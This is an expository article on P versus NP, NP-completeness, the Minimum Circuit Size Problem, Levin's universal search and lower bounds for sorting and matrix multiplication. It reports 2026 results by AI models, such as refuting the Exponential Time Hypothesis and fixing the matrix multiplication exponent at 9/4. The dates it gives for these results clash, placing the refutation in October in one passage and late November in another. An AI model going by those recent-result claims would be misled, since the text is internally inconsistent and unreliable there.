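# P versus NP and the difficulty of finding better algorithms

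## What P versus NP asks, and three meanings of "a better algorithm"

P versus NP is an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Stephen Cook in Canada and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union independently posed the question in the early 1970s, though Kurt Gödel had described a version of it in a 1956 letter. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

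The answer affects how much anyone can gain by looking for better algorithms. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow step by step, and if a problem has no fast algorithm, nobody can find one, however clever they are. But the formal question is narrower than the slogan about checking and solving, and it doesn't cover much of what people want from better algorithms.

### A formula with four variables

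The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. In 3-SAT the formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins at most three variables, or their negations, with "or", and every clause has to come out true. The official description of the prize problem, Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, includes an instance (one particular input) with four variables. With the variables relettered, it reads:

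(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

The formula is satisfied when a and b are true and c and d are false, because a satisfies the first and third clauses, b satisfies the second, and c being false satisfies the fourth. Setting all four variables to true fails because the fourth clause needs at least one of a, c and d to be false. Checking either assignment takes a single pass through the formula.

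Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, and nine of them satisfy this formula, so trial and error soon succeeds. Each extra variable doubles the number of candidates. A computer that tries a billion assignments a second can try every assignment of 30 variables in about a second and of 50 variables in 13 days. With 100 variables there are roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰ assignments, and the same computer needs 40 trillion years. Checking one assignment is still trivial, since a formula with 400 clauses requires looking up at most 1,200 values. At 300 variables the number of candidates exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, a comparison from Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*.

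Some algorithms are faster than trying every assignment. Cook put the growth of the best algorithm then available for 3-SAT at about 1.5ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time for 100 variables from 40 trillion years to about 13 years. Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that by late November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs time exponential in n. Nobody has found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time stays below a fixed power of n.

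### The classes P and NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. For a given algorithm, Cook defines T(n) as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a single number k such that T(n) ≤ nᵏ + k for every n. Because T(n) is a maximum, it measures the worst case, so one slow input of length n determines T(n) even if the algorithm solves all the others quickly.

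NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. More exactly, every input whose answer is yes must have a certificate, a string no longer than a fixed power of the input's length, that passes a polynomial-time check. If the answer is no, no string passes. For SAT the certificate is a satisfying assignment, and for testing whether a number is composite it is a nontrivial divisor. The definition requires certificates only for yes answers. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a comparably short proof, for formulas in general, that no assignment works. Every problem in P is also in NP, since solving a problem is one way to check an answer to it. The open question is whether NP also contains problems outside P.

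A fast algorithm that only decides whether a formula is satisfiable can also be used to find a satisfying assignment. Given a satisfiable formula, one can set the first variable to true and run the algorithm on what remains. If the answer is yes, the variable stays true; if not, it must be false. Repeating this for each variable produces a full assignment for 100 variables from about 100 yes-or-no answers.

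*P =? NP*, a survey by Aaronson (2017), gives the technical reason for drawing the line at polynomials: they are the smallest class of functions that includes the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition. A fast program that calls another fast program therefore remains fast. The line also stays the same when the hardware changes. According to Cook, a Turing machine, the simple theoretical computer that complexity theorists use to state these definitions, can imitate other conventional machine models while at most squaring or cubing the number of steps. Quantum computers may be an exception.

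### Why one fast algorithm would serve all of NP

A reduction translates one problem into another in polynomial time while preserving the answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can be translated into a SAT formula. Each country gets three variables, "red", "green" and "blue", and a clause requiring at least one colour. Each border gets three clauses, one per colour, that forbid both neighbours from having that colour. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and 410 clauses. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the map has a colouring (a country that ends up with two colours can keep either), so a program that solves SAT can also be used to colour maps.

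Suppose translating an input of length n into a formula takes n² steps, so the formula has length at most n², and a SAT algorithm takes m³ steps on a formula of length m. Translating and solving together then take at most n² + n⁶ steps. This is still polynomial, but the exponent is now 6 instead of 3, so even if the SAT algorithm is fast in practice, solving other problems this way might still be slow.

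Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, proved that such a translation into logic exists for every problem in NP. He described the run of a checking program with a formula. A run can be laid out as a table that lists the contents of the memory, the position of the reading head and the internal state of the machine at each step. Cook introduced a variable for each possible entry, such as "square 5 holds a 1 at step 12". He then added clauses requiring that the head is in exactly one place at a time, that the given input is in memory at the start, that each step follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the run ends in acceptance. If the part of memory that holds the certificate is left open, a satisfying assignment is a complete record of a successful check, including the certificate. A check of T steps needs a table with on the order of T² entries,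 so the formula stays polynomial in size. Cook stated the theorem for tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment and are the negations of unsatisfiable ones. He also gave a version with three literals per group.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT and 3-SAT are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would prove that P = NP.

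Levin's route was different. In a two-page note that reached its journal in June 1972, Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, named six search problems, among them covering a set with a given number of subsets, finding a copy of one graph inside another, and filling a grid under rules about which numbers may be neighbours. Levin proved that if any search problem with checkable solutions needs a certain amount of time, then so do these six, up to polynomial factors. (A further theorem in the note concerns an optimal way to search.)

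Karp (1972), in *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, extended the idea to problems that engineers and planners work on by reducing SAT, directly or through intermediate steps, to 20 other problems of covering, packing, routing, assignment and sequencing. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits Karp's paper with first showing how widely the concept applies, and the list of NP-complete problems has since grown into the thousands. Karp recalled in an introduction to a 2010 reprint of his paper that most of the reductions were easy to find.

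Cook, Levin and Karp did not prove that any of these problems is hard. Cook gave no lower bound on the time needed to recognize tautologies, and Levin left open whether a hard search problem exists. Karp's summary, which appears in Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005), was that the theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" intractability. Their work established that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give fast algorithms for all of them, so thousands of separate failures to find one are in effect the same failure.

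### What P ≠ NP would rule out

For SAT, P ≠ NP means that no single algorithm decides all formulas exactly in polynomial time as the formulas grow without limit. It leaves open what algorithms can do if any one of these conditions is relaxed.

"No single algorithm" refers to one fixed program, so there could still be several programs that are each fast on formulas of a certain type. "All formulas" makes the statement about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, then for any given algorithm and any given polynomial, there are inputs of ever larger sizes on which the algorithm either exceeds that polynomial or gives a wrong answer. These inputs may be rare, and may never come up in practice. Cook allows for the possibility that P ≠ NP and yet every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs.

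"Exactly" means the right answer every time. A delivery route one per cent longer than the shortest doesn't solve the formal problem, though it is good enough for a delivery company. But Aaronson points out that for many problems in NP, even finding an answer within a reasonable factor of the best is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The last part, about formulas that grow without limit, is easy to overlook. For formulas of up to 100 variables, or any other fixed maximum, a gigantic table of stored answers would technically count as a fast algorithm. P versus NP is therefore a question about how running time grows, and the answer by itself fixes no number of steps for any input that a person will ever type in. A comparison of n¹⁰⁰, which is polynomial, with 1.0001ⁿ, which is exponential, shows how far the formal notion of "fast" can stray from the ordinary one:

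| Input size n | n¹⁰⁰ | 1.0001ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁶⁰⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁸⁰⁰ | about 10⁴³⁴³ |

The polynomial algorithm takes far too many steps to be usable even at n = 10, while the exponential one is still practical at n = 100,000, ignoring the time needed to read the input. The polynomial algorithm starts to take fewer steps when n reaches about 16.6 million, but by then both step counts have more than 700 digits.

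Such examples are logically possible whether or not P equals NP. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity mentions both P = NP with an algorithm too slow ever to use and P ≠ NP with solvers that do well on the problems people care about. But these examples are a poor description of the algorithms that researchers actually find. Aaronson reports that most of the problems in P that people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms, and that when the first polynomial algorithm for a problem has an exponent like 6 or 10, later work often lowers it. In *Reasons to care* (Windows on Theory, 2013), Boaz Barak compares the idea of an n¹⁰⁰⁰ algorithm for SAT to the idea that the laws of nature differ outside the observed part of the universe. He adds that if someone did find such an algorithm, improving it might deserve more money than the Large Hadron Collider.

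That argument is based on experience, and there are exceptions. The mathematicians Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a large family of graph problems has algorithms with running time proportional to n³, but Cook says the constants are so large that the algorithms are not feasible.

### Exponents, constants and the inputs that occur

The Robertson–Seymour case shows why "a better algorithm" is ambiguous. If an algorithm's running time is c·nᵏ, an improvement can lower the exponent k, lower the constant factor c, or leave the guaranteed running time unchanged but give faster or more accurate answers on the inputs people have in practice.

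Lowering the exponent speeds up an algorithm by a larger factor as the input grows. With a million items and a billion steps a second, an n³ algorithm runs for 32 years and an n² algorithm for about 17 minutes. With a hundred items, both finish in a millisecond or less. Lowering the constant speeds up an algorithm by the same factor at every size, so a tenfold cut turns the 32 years into a little over three. An algorithm with a lower exponent can still be slower on small inputs if its constant is larger. For example, one that takes 10,000·n² steps is faster than one that takes n³ only when the input has more than 10,000 items.

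The third kind of improvement comes mostly from heuristics, methods that work well on many inputs without a guarantee for all of them. This kind is the hardest of the three to study mathematically. In the mid-1970s Karp analysed simple heuristics on random inputs. The analysis succeeded technically, but he had no way to show that the random inputs resembled those that arise in practice. In 2010 he still called the success of many heuristics a mystery.

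P ≠ NP would rule out very little of this. For an NP-complete problem, it would exclude a guaranteed polynomial running time, whatever the exponent. It would not exclude an improvement from 2ⁿ to 1.5ⁿ, which in the example of 100 variables reduced the time from trillions of years to 13 years. For problems already in P, where Aaronson locates much of the research on algorithms, it would not by itself prevent any reduction of the exponent. The question does not cover constant factors or heuristics. Proving that progress in any of these areas must stop would require other theorems or assumptions.

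### Hard to solve, hard to discover, and a cap on intelligence

Discussions of P versus NP often mix up three claims. One is that a problem is hard, meaning that every algorithm for it is slow, including ones nobody has thought of. P ≠ NP is a claim of this type.

How hard a problem is to solve and how hard it is to find a good algorithm for it are separate questions, and a theorem about one does not carry over to the other without further argument. In 1971 Cook could not place the recognition of prime numbers among the problems equivalent to recognizing tautologies, and Karp remembers his frustration at being unable to classify primality, linear programming and graph isomorphism. Primality and linear programming later turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms, so they had always been easy in the technical sense, even before anyone found those algorithms. Conversely, if some search problem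 admits nothing much better than trying every candidate, a beginner can quickly write an algorithm that is about as good as any.

The most ambitious claim is that this kind of hardness limits what an intelligent system can do. This assumes that the system's abilities depend on solving the hard instances exactly and in general. Aaronson rejects the simplest form of the inference. P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, plausibly including the human brain, so it doesn't distinguish people from machines. A machine could also outperform humans without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, since better heuristics than the human ones would be enough.

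The same survey also gives a counterargument. People judge heuristics by the problems they attempt, and they do not attempt searches they know to be hopeless, such as a brute-force search for a proof of a famous conjecture. Everyday success with NP-hard problems may therefore give too optimistic a picture of what is possible if P ≠ NP. This is a reason to think that hardness limits what both humans and machines can do, but it does not quantify how far above human ability that limit would be.

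## What theorems say about the cost of searching for an algorithm

A computer can be given the task of finding an algorithm. The input specifies what the algorithm should do, the output is a program or circuit that does it, and the number of steps the search takes measures its difficulty. Theorists have studied several versions of this task, with very different results. Some versions would be easy if P = NP. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, an optimal search method was published in 1973, but it is far too slow to use. No algorithm can carry out a search that must cover all programs, with no limit on their length or running time.

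### A program together with its proof

Gödel (1956) posed the earliest version in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. A machine can decide whether a formula in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, has a proof n symbols long. If necessary, it can try every string of that length. Gödel wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the machine needs in the worst case and asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

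Gödel wrote that if the number of steps needed to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n grew only like k·n or k·n², a machine could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. The mathematician would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰ strings of 10,000 symbols, but a machine that needed n² steps would finish in a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second.

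Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible. The only lower bound he could see was k·n. He also knew of other problems, such as computing quadratic residue symbols in number theory, where a better method had cut the work from N steps to about log N. He wondered about testing whether a number is prime, too. Von Neumann had cancer and died the following year, and the letter became publicly known only in the late 1980s.

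Algorithm design can also be framed as an NP problem. The input is a specification ("put any list of numbers in increasing order"), a time limit (20·m·log m steps for m numbers, say) and a length n. The task is to find a program and a proof that it meets the specification within the time limit, using at most n symbols in total. A proof checker can check the proof in time polynomial in n. The program and its proof therefore serve as a certificate, so deciding whether such a pair exists is in NP, provided that the input's size is taken to be at least n. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could decide this and also produce the pair by fixing one symbol at a time, just as a yes-or-no algorithm for SAT can be used to find a satisfying assignment.

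Conversely, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every design task of this form. For any SAT formula, one such task is to find a program that ignores its input and prints a satisfying assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, a short program does this, and proving that it works only requires evaluating the formula clause by clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such program exists, and a sound proof system cannot prove that one does. A polynomial-time algorithm for all these tasks would therefore decide SAT in polynomial time.

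This argument establishes worst-case hardness using a logic puzzle written as a request for software, so it does not show that the requests programmers usually receive are hard. The framework also leaves out algorithms that work well but have no short proof, including most heuristics.

### The smallest circuit for a table of values

Another version of the problem replaces proofs with a list of every value the algorithm should produce. For a function with 10 yes-or-no inputs, this table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP, asks whether some circuit with at most s gates reproduces a given table. It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it on every row, so MCSP is in NP. Finding one by trial and error is much harder because there are so many candidates. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams (2024), in *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems*, use an encoding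 that describes a circuit with s gates and n inputs in about s·log₂(s + n) bits. For 100 gates and 10 inputs, that is about 678 bits, which allows about 10²⁰⁴ possible descriptions.

Researchers in the Soviet Union and elsewhere have conjectured since the 1950s that nothing essentially better than exhaustive search exists for this problem. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams refuted the conjecture for one model of computation, circuits, by proving that circuits of size roughly 2 to the power of four-fifths of the description length can solve MCSP. In the example, this reduces 10²⁰⁴ to about 10¹⁶³, ignoring smaller factors. The circuits rely on lookup tables built in advance. The theorem shows that a suitable circuit exists for each input size but gives no quick way to construct it.

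Even a polynomial-time algorithm for MCSP would be of limited use to a designer, because its running time would be polynomial in the size of the table, and a function of 100 bits has a table with about 10³⁰ rows. P = NP would remove the need for the table. In a fifty-year review of the problem for Communications of the ACM, Fortnow observes that it would let one find the smallest circuit for, say, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If P = NP, a computer can quickly work out the right answer for any one input. An input on which a circuit goes wrong is then an easily checked certificate that the circuit is faulty, so P = NP also makes it easy to test a circuit on all inputs of a given size at once. A correct circuit with s gates is therefore an easily checked certificate that such a circuit exists, and P = NP makes it easy to find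 one. Fortnow adds that one would not know why the resulting circuit works.

Whether MCSP is NP-complete is an open question. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) repeats a report that Levin delayed publishing his 1973 note because he hoped to include a proof. In 2000, Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai found one reason a proof is difficult. A deterministic reduction from SAT to MCSP would have to turn every unsatisfiable formula into a table that no small circuit can reproduce. It would therefore produce functions that provably need large circuits, and complexity theorists have sought such proofs for decades with little success. The reductions that Kabanets and Cai considered would imply that some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits.

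Hirahara avoided this obstacle for partial MCSP, in which some rows of the table are left blank and the circuit may output anything for them. Almost every function needs a large circuit, so his randomised reduction can produce hard functions by choosing them at random, and nobody has to prove that a particular function is hard. In the 10-input example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables but only about 2⁶⁷⁸ descriptions of circuits with 100 gates, so all but a tiny fraction of the tables need more gates.

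The theorem shows that even approximating the minimum is NP-hard. In the tables that Hirahara constructs, either a circuit of a certain size gets every filled-in row right, or every circuit up to nᵋ times as large, for a small positive constant ε, does barely better than random guessing on rows drawn from a given distribution. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. An earlier theorem by Rahul Ilango derived the hardness of the partial problem from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. Hirahara's theorem does not use the hypothesis.

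Whether MCSP is NP-complete for complete tables is still open. Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* gave what he considered the strongest evidence so far that it is, though the reduction works in a setting where circuits can consult a shared random function. More recent work has mostly narrowed the ways a proof could go. Ilango's method for partial tables would carry over to complete ones if someone found a function for which a related "simple extension" problem is hard. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) shows that this problem has a polynomial-time algorithm for XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so XOR cannot be that function.

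Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, proved under strong cryptographic assumptions that one type of reduction cannot establish NP-hardness for a version of MCSP that only requires telling small circuits from much larger ones. Reductions of this type translate solutions as well as problems, as in the map-colouring example, where one can read off a colouring from a satisfying assignment. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) then proved, under related assumptions, that a variant called implicit MCSP is NP-hard through a looser type of reduction, although the type that translates solutions cannot work for it. Jackman (2026), in *XOR-SE in PTIME*, still listed the NP-completeness of MCSP as unknown in March 2026. *Reports tagged with MCSP*, a listing on ECCC, the field's main preprint server, showed no proof either in November 2026, though its newest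 entry dated from June.

There is evidence that MCSP is hard, though it could be hard without being NP-complete. Murray and Williams (2017) note in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that a polynomial-time algorithm for MCSP would mean that pseudorandom functions do not exist. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, but their truth tables look random to any efficient algorithm. An MCSP algorithm could distinguish them from truly random functions, which almost never have small circuits.

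*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine the complexity of a given object. It notes that an efficient test for whether a short program exists does not automatically produce the program. Going from recognising to finding is simple for SAT, but may need a separate argument for meta-complexity problems.

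The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that computing this length is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. Most cryptography requires these functions, so if secure cryptography is possible, finding the shortest fast program is hard for more than a few exceptional strings. But the average is over random strings, nearly all of which have no program much shorter than themselves. Algorithm designers usually want programs for highly structured functions, and the theorem does not show how hard those programs are to find.

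### Levin's universal search

Levin's 1973 note describes a method that is, in a precise sense, the best possible for any search problem whose solutions are easy to check. The method runs every program at once and gives less time to the longer ones.

One way to search for an assignment that satisfies a given formula is to run all programs in rounds. The programs are written as strings of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. In round k, every program of length ℓ up to k runs on the formula for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. In round 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. Whenever a program prints an assignment, the search checks it against the formula, counts the checking as part of that program's time, and stops if the assignment passes. Each new round doubles each program's time. Because no program is the beginning of another, the times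 in round k add up to at most 2ᵏ steps.

Suppose a program of ℓ bits solves this formula and checks the answer in t steps. Universal search succeeds by the first round k for which 2^(k−ℓ) is at least t. By the end of that round it has used fewer than 2^(k+1) steps in total, which is less than 4·2^ℓ·t, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs. The factor 4·2^ℓ depends on the length of the program but not on the formula. Universal search is therefore at most a constant factor slower than any SAT solver, if the solver's time includes checking its answers.

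The constant is enormous, even without the 4:

| Length of the program | About as long as | Factor 2^ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 6 characters of text | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters, or two lines of code | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

If a 50-bit program took a millionth of a second, universal search could take 36 years to get the same answer. For a 1,000-bit program, which is about two lines of code, the search would take far too long to be practical, however fast the program was. Useful SAT solvers are much longer than that.

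The theorem has a strange consequence. If P = NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, and universal search then does so as well, because multiplying a polynomial by a constant leaves it polynomial. A polynomial-time method for finding solutions would already exist, and Levin would have written it down half a century ago. (It would still need a stopping rule for formulas that have no solution, since on those it runs forever. If P = NP, some limit of the form c·nᵏ steps would be enough, but the argument doesn't supply c or k.)

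Discovering an algorithm therefore increases the running time by only a constant factor, which the definition of P ignores. This is a serious problem for using P versus NP to measure how hard it is to invent algorithms.

The constant is also not a lower bound on the work needed to invent an algorithm. The method gives each program a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length, but the proof works for any positive shares that add up to no more than one. The slowdown is roughly one divided by the successful program's share. Someone who knows enough to narrow the field to a thousand equally likely candidates therefore faces a slowdown of about 1,000 instead of 10³⁰¹. The huge numbers in the table apply to a search that uses no knowledge except the length of a program.

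### When answers are hard to check

Universal search depends on recognising a correct answer, which is difficult for many tasks. For example, a computer cannot quickly check a claim that White can force a win from a given chess position. Marcus Hutter extended Levin's idea to such tasks in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), by checking programs instead of answers.

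Hutter's method starts from any program that computes the right function, however slowly. It spends a tenth of its time working through all possible proofs and collecting programs that provably compute the same function, each with a proven limit on its running time. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the given input, and the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. For every program with such a proof, the method's total time is at most five times that program's proven limit, plus a multiple of the time needed to calculate the limit, plus a constant that does not depend on the input.

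The factor is five instead of 2^ℓ, but the added constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Finding a proof of 10,000 bits, about 1,250 characters, may take on the order of 10³⁰¹⁰ steps. The constant becomes negligible on large enough inputs, but no input that large will ever occur.

Despite Hutter's guarantee, some problems have no best algorithm, even up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his speedup theorem. There is a computable function such that, for any program that computes it in T(n) steps, another program computes it in at most log T(n) steps on all sufficiently large inputs. The theorem also applies to the faster program, so the improvements never end. Such functions exist for any other computable degree of speedup, however drastic.

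Blum's theorem is consistent with Levin's. For problems with quickly checkable solutions, such as finding a satisfying assignment, unlimited speedup is impossible because universal search is already within a constant factor of the best program, once checking time is included. Blum constructed his functions specifically to allow such speedup. Hutter's method is also a program for such a function, so it has much faster rivals, but they cannot all have the proofs and easily calculated limits that the method searches for. The theorem proves that faster programs exist but gives no general way to find them, so it is a weak basis for expecting endless progress on problems of practical interest.

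Undecidability is a different kind of limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. A perfect optimiser, which would turn any program into the shortest equivalent one, is therefore impossible. It would turn every program that never stops and never prints anything into the shortest endless loop, so checking for that loop would identify those programs. For a similar reason, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira note, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string when that program's running time is unlimited.

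These limits apply to methods that must succeed on every program. They disappear when the length of the program and its proof is bounded, because a computer can then try all candidates in finite time. Gödel made the same point about mathematics when he noted that the undecidability of logic does not rule out fast proof search. The obstacle in the bounded task is the number of candidates, so P versus NP becomes relevant again.

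### One task or a family of tasks

Designing algorithms is NP-hard, and P probably differs from NP. As the SAT construction showed, P ≠ NP means that no polynomial-time method succeeds on all design tasks of growing size. But finding a better algorithm for SAT is a single task with a fixed specification, so this result does not imply that no system can be good at designing algorithms.

Asymptotic hardness results do not bound the difficulty of a single task. One such task is to determine whether some program, at most a million symbols long including its proof, solves 3-SAT in fewer than 1.2ⁿ steps. The question has a definite answer, and if such a program exists, another program can print it. Finding it might take an afternoon or longer than the age of the universe, and either is compatible with both P = NP and P ≠ NP. Showing that the search is long would require a lower bound on the number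 of steps for this specific instance, and complexity theory has almost no bounds of that kind.

People have solved individual instances of NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, but this does not change the problems' NP-completeness. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and that by May 2004 a computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine had shown that no shorter one exists.

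In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding faster algorithms for 3-SAT. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis about 25 years earlier and that much research had come to rely on it. Here too, no one could have told from the NP-hardness of algorithm design in general whether such algorithms would be found.

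A good reply to this objection is that most people care whether an intelligent system can keep improving algorithms, not just whether it can improve one once. The tasks would include SAT, scheduling, simulation, the training of its own successors and whatever comes next. Together these tasks do form a family, and their specifications and proofs can keep getting longer. If the family is rich enough, P ≠ NP implies that no fixed polynomial-time method can handle all of it, and a system that works through the family will eventually reach tasks that it cannot solve in a reasonable time.

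The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it assumes that the tasks that actually come up include the hard ones, which P ≠ NP does not guarantee. The proof of hardness used disguised SAT formulas, and a designer may never meet a difficult one. A system can also choose which tasks to attempt, use a program that performs well in tests without waiting for a proof, and reuse what it learned from one task on the next. Reuse also has limits. The circuits of Hirahara and colleagues are a kind of best case for preparation, with tables that help on every possible input, and they still take time exponential in the length of the description. However, they have to handle every table or string, including those unlike anything seen before.

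The reply can also be made without relying on the worst case, by considering how much new information each improvement needs. In universal search, every additional 10 bits of program length multiply the work by about 1,000. If each better algorithm for a problem were 10 bits longer than the last, and the designer had no way to guess those bits, each improvement would take about 1,000 times as much work as the one before. If experience let the designer guess eight of the ten bits, it would take only four times as much. For the algorithms people want, no theorem establishes how many new bits each improvement needs or how many a designer can guess, so the rate at which improvement gets harder has to be estimated from observation.

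## What has been proved about the fastest possible algorithms

For some tasks, theorems establish how good the best algorithm can be. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a given number of steps. Strong lower bounds used to be rare. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacked the tools to prove them without assuming something like P ≠ NP. But on 23 and 24 November 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved strong lower bounds for three central problems.

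Each of these bounds applies to a particular model of computation, which specifies the operations an algorithm may use. The classic bound on sorting, for example, depends heavily on which operations are allowed.

### Sorting by comparisons

Suppose a program must sort n different items and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items can arrive in n! = n·(n−1)·…·2·1 different orders, and each order needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. If 2ᵏ is less than n!, two of the orders must produce the same outcomes. The program then rearranges both the same way, and at least one comes out wrong. A correct program therefore needs 2ᵏ ≥ n!, so k ≥ log₂(n!).

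Three items have six possible orders. Two comparisons can distinguish only four cases, so sorting three items sometimes takes a third. In general, k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k cases, and n items have n! possible orders, so any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so log₂(n!) is at least (n/2)·log₂(n/2). A more careful estimate gives about n·log₂ n − 1.44n.

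For a million items, the bound is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, never needs more than 19.0 million. No comparison method can reduce that worst case by as much as 2.5 per cent.

Sorting a million exam marks between 0 and 100 is much easier. A program can keep 101 counters, read each mark once, add one to the matching counter, and then write out the right number of zeros, ones, twos and so on. This takes about two million steps and no comparisons between marks. The theorem doesn't apply here because using a mark to select a counter is a single step with 101 possible outcomes, and the proof assumes that each step has only two. A program can sort larger whole numbers in a similar way. For nine-digit numbers, it needs only three passes, each distributing the numbers into 1,000 bins according to three of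 their digits, starting with the last three.

### Matrix multiplication has exponent 9/4

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices produces n² entries, each a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method uses n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be smaller matrices, so the saving repeats at every scale. His method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64, and it lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, about 2.81.

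The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that the running time of algorithms for multiplying two n × n matrices can get arbitrarily close to. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that ω must be at least 2, because any algorithm has to output n² entries. They lowered the best upper bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286. According to Bill Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.37117 in August 2026, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers. A later version of OpenAI's proof covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic.

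The effect on a 1,000 × 1,000 multiplication, ignoring constant factors, is:

| Method or limit | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 1 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 264 million |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.37117 | 13 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.6 million |
| Entries in the answer | 2 | 1 million |

On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, cannot go below 2.25, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof, which Kasanmascheff outlines in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, assumes a lower exponent and derives a contradiction. It starts with networks that check a list for repeated values by sorting it and comparing neighbours. It establishes a minimum size for these networks, counting wires and junctions, when each junction handles at most three bits.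 If ω were below 9/4, algebraic identities from fast matrix multiplication could be used to compress many of these networks into one, even though each works on a separate list. Repeating the compression would make the network smaller than the minimum, which is impossible.

The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits, which treat the matrix entries as variables and compute the product exactly by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Any such circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions, no matter how many additions and subtractions it uses. For n = 1,000, that is 2.8 million. The bound is weak for small matrices. For the 2 × 2 case it gives only three multiplications, while the minimum is seven, and it exceeds the number of entries in the answer only when n is above 16.

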